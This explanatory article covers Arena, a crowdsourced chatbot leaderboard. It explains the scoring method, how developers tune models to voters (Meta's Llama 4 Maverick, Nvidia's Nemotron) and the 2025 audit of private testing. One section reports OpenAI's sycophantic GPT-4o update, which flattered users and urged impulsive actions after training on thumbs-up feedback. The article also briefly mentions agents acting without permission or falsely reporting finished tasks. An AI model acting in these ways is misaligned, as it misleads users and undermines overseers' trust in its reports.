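# Crowdsourced chatbot leaderboards as a preference signal shared by rival AI developers

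## How one public vote ranks the chatbots of rival developers

Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI chatbots, read both answers and vote for the better one. The company that runs the site uses these votes to rank models from rival developers, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The site opened in 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Developers quote the ranking, test unreleased models on the site and can learn from the votes.

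If many developers want to please the same leaderboard visitors, those visitors' taste may shape the manner of most major chatbots, and perhaps the values their answers express. In 2025, critics also complained that a few large developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Both concerns depend on how the leaderboard turns votes into scores.

### A battle, step by step

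*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the site's creators described their system, explains how Arena runs each comparison, which it calls a battle. A visitor writes their own prompt, which can be of any kind, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, then votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. A filter discards conversations that mention a model or company by name, because the name could reveal which model is answering.

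Chiang and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers rather than score them out of ten, because a crowd of strangers shares no marking standard. This simple format doesn't record why a visitor preferred an answer. The vote looks the same whether the visitor checked the facts, liked the layout or found the tone friendlier.

Some votes now come from people who never asked for a comparison. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models in March 2026. Since 12 May it has counted votes from these battles in the ranking, but only those that favour one model over the other. The new data was biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

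### From votes to a score

The ranking rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each competitor one number for strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. If model A has the score a and model B the score b, then on Arena's scale

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

The 400 is a convention from the Elo ratings of chess players. Arena published Elo scores in its early days, and Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley-Terry fit because it gives better statistical estimates. (They write the formula with natural exponentials and no 400; one unit on their scale equals about 174 Arena points.)

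If model A leads model B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so A should win 64% of the decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. The calculation also works in reverse. If A takes 640 of 1,000 decisive votes against B, its odds are 640 to 360, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of those odds is about 100 points. Because the predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding 500 points to every model would change none of them, and a score of 1,500 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

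Arena has too many models, hundreds of them, to work out each pair separately, so it looks for the set of scores that makes the collected votes most probable. In the system that Chiang and colleagues described, the site shows a pair far more often when another vote on it would do most to reduce uncertainty. The system then divides each vote's weight by the chance that the site would show that pair, so that frequent pairings don't dominate the result.

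The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength, so advantages add up. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A must lead C by 100. The predicted shares are 57% for each 50-point lead and 64% for the 100-point lead. The formula cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also cannot represent a model that wins on computer code and loses on poetry. Such a model gets one score, averaged over whatever prompts the visitors brought, and that score could change with a different crowd or different prompts.

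Chiang and colleagues do not claim that the formula is literally true, but they point out that, with a suitably robust calculation, the margins of error hold in large samples even when its assumptions fail. This protection is limited, because Arena then estimates only the single number that best summarises this crowd's votes on its own prompts.

The formula can also include extra terms. Arena added one for the bias towards the left-hand answer, so that fitting the formula estimates the size of the bias and keeps it out of the models' scores. It did the same for the advantage of a shared developer. Arena's style control adjusts for the length and formatting of answers in the same way.

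### How little separates the leading models

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points. The right-hand column below applies the formula to its lead over some of the other models.

| Model | Place | Score | Share of decisive votes that Gemini 4 Carbon should win against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
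| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2 | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 4 | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5 | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 12 | 1,498 | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | below 15 | 1,436 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | below 15 | 1,305 | 78.2% |

The model in twelfth place should win about 46 of every 100 decisive votes against the leader. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at about a hundredth of the leader's price, should win 37. Granite 4.1 8B, a very small model by current standards, should win more than one in five.

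With gaps this narrow, a slight advantage in manner can decide a model's rank. If the developer of a model at 1,498 points made its answers a little more pleasant to read without changing their substance, and two in every hundred voters switched to it as a result, its share of votes against an equally strong opponent would rise from 50% to 52%. The model would gain 14 points and move from twelfth place to 1,512 points, level with the models in third and fourth. If four in every hundred voters switched, it would gain 28 points and finish one point short of the top. Style control reduces this effect by adjusting for length and formatting, but voters can also favor a model for its tone or phrasing.

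Chance alone can also change the order of models within the top group. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of Arena's tables, lists a margin of error for each score. For the week of 16 to 22 November, the margin was 10 points either way for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 4,262 votes, and 3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which had 84,188. Chiang and colleagues proposed ranking one model below another only when its whole range, including the margin of error, lies below the other's. By that rule, the first three models in the digest, all Google's, share first place. IT之家 reported that the top two scores were unchanged the following week.

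More votes will narrow these margins, but they will not remove a preference that voters share. If most visitors prefer a certain style, a million more votes will only measure that preference more precisely, and it will stay in the score unless Arena identifies it and adds a term for it. The margin of error therefore reflects how precisely Arena has measured its voters' preferences, not whether voters have good reasons for them.

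The text table also doesn't track general ability very closely. Six Anthropic models score between 1,501 and 1,507 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 is one point above Claude Fable 5.2, which came out more than half a year later. OpenAI has no model in the top fifteen, but it had four of the top ten in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, according to IT之家's digest for the same week. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came first in that ranking. Visitors to the text table judge everyday chat, which may no longer show the differences between generations of models at this level.

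### From Berkeley project to company

Chiang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. They were already working with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral to add those companies' newest models to the site, and they described their ranking as one of the most cited in the field.

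The project has grown quickly since then. In April 2025 it reported more than 3 million votes, over 400 public models and over 300 tests of models before release. It became a company that spring and raised $100 million in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In September 2025 it began selling evaluations, partly intended for model developers, so it can now earn money from the companies it ranks. It announced a further $150 million in January 2026 in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, and three weeks later it shortened its name from LMArena to Arena.

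On 29 June 2026 Arena reported an audience of more than 10 million people a month, totals of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, and revenue at a yearly rate of $100 million. The vote total is much larger than the 9.2 million in the text table because it covers the whole site, which also ranks models for images, video, web search and code.

In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In its announcement, quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026), Arena argues that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to examine AI in real use, a role Arena proposes to fill. Arena also introduced a new ranking,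 the Alignment Index, which checks for problems such as agents acting without permission or falsely reporting a task as finished. The index draws on records of agents at work, so the public vote is no longer the basis of everything Arena publishes, though it is still the basis of the text ranking.

Models from rival developers routinely appear together on Arena's text leaderboard. On 25 September 2026, Arena added five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the maker of Grok.

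### How votes can reach a model

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and acquires most of its knowledge and command of language. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers, so that it responds to a request where a purely pretrained model might just continue the text. Preference tuning then moves the model towards answers that people like. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a verdict on which answer is better. It can train the chatbot on these pairs directly, or it can first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the verdicts and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

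An Arena battle produces a prompt, two answers and a winner, the kind of record used in preference tuning. Chiang and colleagues promised to publicly release more than 100,000 of these votes, which would let even developers with no model on the site use them.

Arena's votes can also indirectly influence which model the public gets. A developer can keep the votes out of its training data entirely, enter several candidate models on the site and release the one that visitors like best.

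### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of Arena tend to run together three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

The most basic claim is that rival developers aim at the same votes. A good ranking is useful for publicity, but that does not show that a developer changed its model to get one. Better evidence would be a developer's own account of tuning a model on Arena's data or choosing a version by its Arena score. In LMArena's *LMArena and The Future of AI Reliability* (2025), Bucky Moore of Lightspeed came close to making the claim when he called the site's signal "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". His remark is weak evidence because his firm was investing in Arena at the time and he named no developer.

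The claim that the published scores are skewed, meaning that some developers' scores overstate how much voters like their models, is about measurement and is separate from whether developers train on Arena votes. The scores could be skewed even if nobody had ever trained a model on a vote, because a developer that tests many versions and publishes the highest score benefits from luck as well as quality. They could also be free of this skew even if every developer trained on the votes.

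The most consequential claim is that the common target makes models alike. That would require developers to pursue the same votes, but pursuing them would not be enough, because voters differ and one developer might win them with brevity while another wins them with thoroughness. Models could also grow alike for reasons unrelated to Arena. Developers pretrain on much of the same web text, and some fine-tune their models on answers written by a competitor's model. A resemblance between two finished chatbots fits all of these explanations equally well. Tying it to the shared vote requires an experiment that varies what a model learns from while holding the rest of its training fixed.

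## Cases of developers tuning models to the public vote

In mid-2025 Arena, then called LMArena, told its visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which models developers release. The company has an interest in saying this because its business depends on developers finding the votes useful. Accounts from developers, reporters and outside researchers support parts of the claim. A developer can use votes to pick a version of a model, train on Arena's conversations, fit an automatic judge to the votes or buy an analysis of them. Developers have a reason to do these things because a high rank brings publicity.

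### Choosing a version by its votes

LMArena openly offers private testing, in which developers enter unreleased models under codenames. It says this helps them "experiment and learn about what to release publicly". LMArena later disclosed that Google had tested its image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on the site as Nano-Banana.

It is harder to establish how much the votes affect the final choice. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena led by researchers at the developer Cohere, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write that a developer near the end of development usually has several candidate models that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. They say a clear lead on Arena can then tip the decision. Their account is plausible because it comes from people who build models, but it doesn't document any particular decision.

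Google and OpenAI traded first place in November 2024. On 14 November, Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 tied for first with an OpenAI model from September. A new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o took the lead on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with Gemini-Exp-1121. Willison recorded the exchange at the time in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121* (2024). Another Google model took first place on 6 December, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024).

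Singh and colleagues argue that nobody develops and tests a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several versions at once. Contemporary reports partly support this. Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* (2024) reports that Gemini-Exp-1114 had more than 6,000 votes from the preceding week when Arena announced its score of 1,344. TestingCatalog's *Google AI Studio unveils experimental model now ranked 1 on LMArena* (2024) quotes Arena's post of 21 November, which put the successor 20 points higher on the day it came out. Visitors must therefore have voted on both models before Google released them.

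That shows Google tested models privately, but not how many other versions it had on the site or whether the votes decided which one it released. A developer that trains continuously could also have submitted each new version in turn. (Singh and colleagues counted private variants directly in early 2025 and found 27 from Meta.) Still, choosing well among versions could have produced the gains, since a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of decisive votes.

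Part of Google's advantage came from how its model presented answers. On the day its successor arrived, Gemini-Exp-1114 ranked third in the ordinary ranking and fifth with style control. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* (2024) had already reported that the model's lead depended on formatting. A model that writes long, tidy answers will drop under style control whether its developer trained it to write them to win votes or for some other reason.

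### Llama 4 Maverick

In the best-documented case, Meta's chief executive has confirmed the tuning. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two downloadable models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch post advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which placed that version second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o. *Llama 4* (2025), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, called the score the flagship result of the release and criticised Meta for withholding the model that had earned it.

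The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that testers soon noticed the downloadable Maverick behaved differently from the one on Arena. The Arena entry was a separate version, which Meta described as "optimized for conversationality". Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (2025) pointed out that Arena did not expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, although nothing indicated that the score belonged to a model readers couldn't get.

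Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on outside services that were still setting the models up. Training on a test set means learning the answers to a fixed exam, so his denial did not address the accusation about the Arena version, which only had to please voters.

Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, announced that it would add the downloadable Maverick to the ranking, and changed its policies. It also wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised to optimise for human preference. According to The Decoder, the model's answers in the published battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. By 12 April the downloadable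 version ranked 32nd.

Style control, which corrects for length and formatting, would have exposed only a little of this. It lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Either the customised model also gave better answers, or voters liked something else about its manner, such as its tone. The published ranks don't show which explanation is right.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the episode later that month in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). When Patel brought up Maverick's rank, by then 35th, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He added that trying too hard to do well on benchmarks of this kind had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback in Meta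 AI, Meta's assistant. His admission that his team could tune a model for the ranking is more reliable than his criticism of it, because he had an obvious motive to belittle a ranking in which his model was doing badly and much less to gain from the admission.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* (2026). His remark covers Llama 4's benchmarks in general, which suggests that the Arena entry was part of a wider practice rather than a labelling lapse. In contrast to the mood of the podcast, Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

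Zuckerberg didn't say what data the team had used to tune the model. The team may have trained it on Arena's votes, on judgments that Meta collected itself, or on examples of longer and friendlier answers that staff expected voters to like. The case is therefore evidence that a developer tuned a model to do well in the vote, but not that it used any votes in training.

Outsiders noticed Meta's case because the company entered one model in Arena and released another. If a developer releases the same model it tuned to Arena's visitors, there is no mismatch to find, and the public sees only a popular chatbot. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is.

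### Training on Arena's conversations

Developers can obtain visitors' prompts in several ways. Singh and colleagues explain that a developer that serves its own model to Arena receives every prompt visitors send to that model, but not the votes. If another company hosts the model, its developer can ask Arena for 20% of the data on the model's battles, including votes. LMArena confirms that it gives developers a share of the data "to help them improve their models", and it also publishes some datasets.

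Outsiders mostly have to infer how the largest developers use this data. Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers use it to gain an advantage. Their own training experiment showed that the data can help, but they could not see into other companies' training. They note that a developer could use the conversations without training on them, either to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its training data or to write artificial examples that resemble them. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either use.

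Old conversations help developers tune a model only if future visitors ask similar things. LMArena says that about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh and concludes that no model can plan for them, but that leaves about 30% that are not fresh. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 were sent to them again word for word in January 2025. A model can also get better at the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask without having seen the exact questions.

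*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of Nvidia's open models, describes how the company used Arena data to train it. For supervised fine-tuning, Nvidia took users' prompts from LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Arena's founders, and from a similar collection called WildChat. It had one open model from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen family write the answers. This stage used the public's prompts but not its votes. It also taught Nvidia's model to answer as its competitors' models do, so any resulting resemblance would not be due to voters' preferences.

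The votes came in at the preference-tuning stage. Nvidia first trained a reward model, starting from one of the two Qwen models that had written answers for the fine-tuning stage. Its training data combined HelpSteer3, an existing set of graded comparisons, with artificial safety examples and part of a public release of about 140,000 Arena battles. The reward model reads a conversation and two possible replies, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and grades each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. It also places the pair on a scale from 1 (the first reply is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). During training Nvidia scored each attempt with the formula

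R = −10F − |p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |pᵣ − gᵣ|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the grades that the reward model predicts for the two replies, pᵣ is its predicted placing of the pair, and the g values are the corresponding grades and placing in the data. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the replies are graded 4 and 2 in the data and the pair is placed at 2, while the reward model predicts 3, 2 and 3. It scores −2 because it is off by one on the first grade and by one on the placing. Training pushes the reward model towards a perfect prediction, which scores 0.

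Nvidia then used the reward model to train the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote 16 replies. Judging every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranged the replies in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. Each reply came first in one of its two comparisons and second in the other, to limit the advantage from position. Its basic reward was its average grade from the two comparisons. If two replies had equal grades, Nvidia used the placing to separate them. For example, if both replies got a 4 and the placing was 2, the first reply's grade would rise to 5.5 and the second's would fall to 2.5.

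This documents a complete path from Arena votes to a model that people can use. But the votes were one of three ingredients, and Nvidia could counteract what the reward model encouraged. When the chatbot's output grew rapidly longer, mostly in the private reasoning before its answer, the company added a length control and a bonus for good, brief answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the data, the reward-model recipe and both measures for another model.

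The ranking can also guide training without individual votes. *CHARM* (2025) proposes a method for calibrating reward models with Arena scores. Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena's visitors, uses an AI model instead of human voters to compare answers. Singh and colleagues report that its results have a 98.6% correlation with the public ranking, so a developer can estimate how voters would receive a model before any of them see it. Nvidia included a later version of the test among the results for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). This doesn't show that Nvidia trained the model to raise its score, although the test makes that easy to try.

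### Paying for the votes and advertising the rank

Since September 2025 developers have also been able to buy detailed evaluations of their models based on feedback from LMArena's visitors. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* (2025) also offers samples of that feedback for checking the results, and guaranteed delivery times. The stated purpose is to help customers understand strengths and weaknesses and "ultimately, to improve their models". At the launch LMArena had more than 3 million users and 2 million votes a month.

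Arena promised to evaluate all models by the same method regardless of its commercial interests, to keep a sizeable share of its sampling for public and open models, and to offer flexible pricing to non-profits. These promises protect the fairness of the ranking, but a paying developer can still learn where and why its model loses, while others see mainly the public tables. This could help the paying developer please voters even if Arena counts every vote impartially.

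Annualised revenue from the service (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 million when SiliconANGLE reported on it in January 2026, and it reached $100 million eight months after the launch. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced the milestone in *$100M in eight months* (2026) and told voters that they were "guiding AI towards your values". According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, the income is not recurring and depends on how much customers use the service, so the annual figure could fall quickly.

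Spending on this scale is better evidence of demand than an investor's praise, but it is still indirect evidence about training. The customers include businesses that may only want to know which existing model to use, as well as developers, who might buy an evaluation to check a finished model and change nothing.

LMArena has always been open about developers tuning models to its voters, and it does not object to the practice itself. In its mid-2025 account of model testing, it called it "incredible" that pre-release testing and data help models optimise for people's preferences. Months earlier it had objected to a model that Meta had customised for the same purpose, but its complaint was that Meta had not made the customisation clear. Singh and colleagues agree that developers can use the site to optimise for its voters, but disagree with LMArena about whether this improves the models or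 merely fits them to one leaderboard.

A good rank is valuable to a developer for more than feedback. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* (2026) reports that Arena's rankings influence funding, product launches and publicity across the industry. Meta's launch post used a score in a sentence about Maverick's value for money, although the score belonged to another version. Arena itself announced Google's new rank on the day of the release. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, says that OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate their models on the site, but he was announcing his firm's investment in it. These examples establish a motive for tuning to the vote, but showing that a particular developer acted on it takes evidence of the kind that exists for Meta.

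### Feedback from developers' own users

The largest developers can learn what people like from their own users, without Arena. In April 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and Zuckerberg said Meta AI had almost a billion monthly users. These users' reactions provide far more feedback than Arena's votes, and competitors can't see it. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would mainly follow what its users say they want and what their behaviour shows they want.

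An OpenAI update that same month shows what such feedback can do to a model. On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

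OpenAI traced part of the problem to training, where it rates a model's answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

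User approval also helped the update pass its final review. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The users seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

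OpenAI's two accounts don't mention Arena, and their explanation doesn't depend on it, because feedback from the company's own users was enough to reward flattery. If the users of other chatbots have similar tastes, developers training on private feedback could make their models more alike without a shared leaderboard. Private feedback could also make the models less alike. Zuckerberg observed that people don't generally write code in WhatsApp, where Meta AI gets most of its use, while Anthropic has concentrated on coding, and he expected more specialisation.

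OpenAI could not say exactly how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed, even though it knew what had gone into the model and could compare the new version with the old one. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, and its early assessment was only that each may have played a part. Someone looking for the influence of Arena's votes in a rival's finished chatbot usually doesn't know what went into it and can't make that comparison.

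## The 2025 audit of private testing and selective reporting

Singh and colleagues recorded which models Arena showed its visitors for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit published in April 2025. They concluded that Arena let a few large developers test many models in private and publish only the scores they liked, and that it gave those developers more battles and therefore more data. LMArena rejected most of these conclusions in a point-by-point reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but did not challenge most of the underlying counts.

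### Auditors who also compete

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere and another for the Allen Institute for AI, both of which have their own models on Arena. The authors disclose Cohere's entries, but the company would still benefit from rules that gave smaller developers more battles. The authors' counts are easier to trust than their conclusions because they published their method and the alias of every private variant they found, and asked developers to correct any mistakes.

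The study grew out of a complaint by Cohere, which submitted Aya Expanse, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), to Arena in October 2024. Its staff thought Arena was showing the model less often than proprietary ones, and in November they asked the organisers why. During those talks they learned that some developers were testing several variants at once. In December the organisers published a policy that, according to the study's authors, committed Arena to consistent sampling. The authors still saw differences in sampling, so they began collecting data in January 2025.

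The audit covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, but most of those battles contributed little to its main findings. They came from Arena's own data releases, usually without the conversations, and the authors used them mainly to track changes in visitors' languages. They took the number of battles each public model had played from 14,300 entries in old leaderboards. Arena appears to remove private variants from both kinds of data before publishing them, so the authors counted private variants on the main leaderboard using 5,864 battles they collected themselves.

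### Asking the models who they were

From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a script that opened about 150 battles a day. It asked both models "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked who had trained them. It then asked a question with one obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena's filter removes such battles, so these votes should not have affected the ranking.

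The authors assigned each alias to the developer named in the model's answers. For example, 73 answers from the model with the alias "kronus" identified it as Llama, trained by Meta. The authors matched 64 private models to ten developers this way and could not place another 14. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They also found 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found no variants from academic laboratories on either leaderboard.

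A model's answers about who made it can be wrong. A model that another company builds on Llama may still identify itself as Llama, and some of Arena's own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT. The audit attributed seven of the 27 Meta variants, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, on the basis of one to four answers each. Without them Meta would still have 20, twice Google's total. The true number could also be higher, because one of the 14 models the audit could not attribute was called anonymous-engine-1, and anonymous-engine-2 was attributed to Meta. Arena did not dispute the count.

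"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses battles collected just before Meta released Llama 4, and it acknowledges that it may undercount private testing by developers with fewer launches in that period. It sometimes places all 27 of Meta's variants in March, but its own records show two of them in February.

Singh and colleagues established that Meta had many private variants to choose from, and under Arena's rules, Meta would learn their scores while the public would not. The researchers never saw those scores, so they could not show that Meta published the highest-scoring variant. Mark Zuckerberg's admission that his team had tuned a version for the ranking makes it more likely that Meta did, but he didn't say how the team had chosen that version.

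### What Arena had disclosed

Singh and colleagues describe the permission to test many variants as an unstated policy. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, set out those rules in a policy. A developer could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The organisers would collect votes until the score settled or the developer withdrew the model. They would then privately give the developer the score and up to 20% of the votes, and take the model off the site. Only models the public could use would appear on the leaderboard.

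Readers of the policy could therefore know that private tests took place and that their scores stayed hidden. But LMSYS described the procedure for a single model and did not say how many models a developer could test at once. Arena effectively conceded this point in its reply by promising that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants.

The dispute over "retraction" is also largely about definitions. "The Leaderboard Illusion" says that developers can retract scores they dislike. Arena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, so in its view an unreleased variant has no public score to retract. Both descriptions fit the same events, in which a developer enters several variants, learns how voters rate them and releases one. Arena regards this as a useful service. The paper accepts that private testing has legitimate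 uses, but calls for all the scores to be published.

Arena disputes that it favoured large developers. It says any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The audit's own scraping found six from Cohere over a slightly shorter period.

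Either number shows that Cohere could test several variants once it knew about the option, but not that Arena had told everyone about it. The authors say that Cohere had never tested privately before and that it entered its four text variants for the audit's experiments. Arena's comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the two heaviest users. The authors suspect that only certain developers knew of the option, since no academic laboratory used it, but these laboratories also build fewer models and have less reason to hide them. A record of whom Arena invited, and whom it turned away for lack of capacity, would help settle the matter, but neither side has published one.

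The audit's criticism of "coordination among a handful of providers" goes further than its evidence. Its data show several developers using the same service heavily, but not that they coordinated with one another.

### Who received the data

Singh and colleagues used the number of battles each developer's public models had played to estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. An average per model is a fairer comparison, because these figures set single companies against a large group of models, some of them from Meta and Google. In the table, all models outside the two open groups are assumed to be proprietary.

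| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

By this measure, an average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as an open-source one. These differences are smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The company totals are large partly because OpenAI and Google had many models on the site.

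Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%, because the authors had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Most of this disagreement is over the meaning of "open". The authors call models "open-source" only if they have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and count those with more restrictive licences, including Llama and Gemma, as open-weight. Their two groups add up to 38.6%, 2.3 points below Arena's figure, so proprietary models make up about 60% of the total by either count.

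These shares measure how much data could have reached each developer, not how much it kept or used. They also exclude private variants, so a developer that tested heavily in private received more data than its share indicates.

Singh and colleagues kept the main figures when they presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their conference abstract included the 27 variants and the shares of 20.4%, 19.2% and 29.7%, but no longer named the companies. The slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated the 61.4% figure for proprietary models.

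### How often Arena showed each model

Part of the difference in data comes from how often Arena picks each model for a battle. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles recorded for the audit on 28 February 2025, and a private Google variant called enigma appeared in 52 of 152 on 31 January, about 34% in each case. Reka, a small developer, reached at most 3.3% (5 of 151 battles).

These are single-day peaks from small samples. Allowing for chance, GPT-4.5's true rate that day could have been from about 26% to 44%, and Reka's from about 1% to 8%. Chance alone can't explain the gap, but comparing peaks exaggerates it. Google had about 25 models in the scraped battles and Reka had one, so Google had far more opportunities to record an unusually high daily rate.

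Sampling rates also varied widely within each company. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B peaked at 4.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus peaked at 1.7%, lower than Reka's peak. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, because visitors then enjoy the site more. "The Leaderboard Illusion" adds that Arena gives new models, including private variants, more battles, which leaves fewer for older public ones.

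The two sides agree on most of these facts but disagree about what the sampling should achieve. Singh and colleagues want Arena to use the rule its creators proposed in 2024, which favours pairs of models whose result is still uncertain. Under that rule, new models would still get extra battles because they have few votes, but leading models with tens of thousands of votes generally would not, however much visitors like talking to them.

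### Retired models

Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues classed 205 of the 243 public models as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena had cut their battles to almost nothing without telling the developers. They put a model in this group if it had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

The count of 205 silent retirements appears to include models that Arena had listed as retired. In the paper's breakdown, 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones were inactive for any reason, which comes to about 205. Removing the listed ones leaves about 167, which, unlike 205, fits the paper's statement that 64% of the silent retirements were open models. Silent retirement was still common, but proprietary and open models differed mainly in how often Arena listed their retirement. Arena did not contest the count and promised to mark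 retired models clearly.

Retiring a model ends its developer's supply of fresh data, and can also distort the ranking if visitors begin to ask different things. The audit tested this in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model D won only 10% of its battles against model B on one task, but 80% on the other. The simulation ran 1,000 battles mostly on the task where D did badly, then 1,000 mostly on the other. Retiring D after the first 1,000 changed the final order of the models, because D missed the later battles that would have improved its record.

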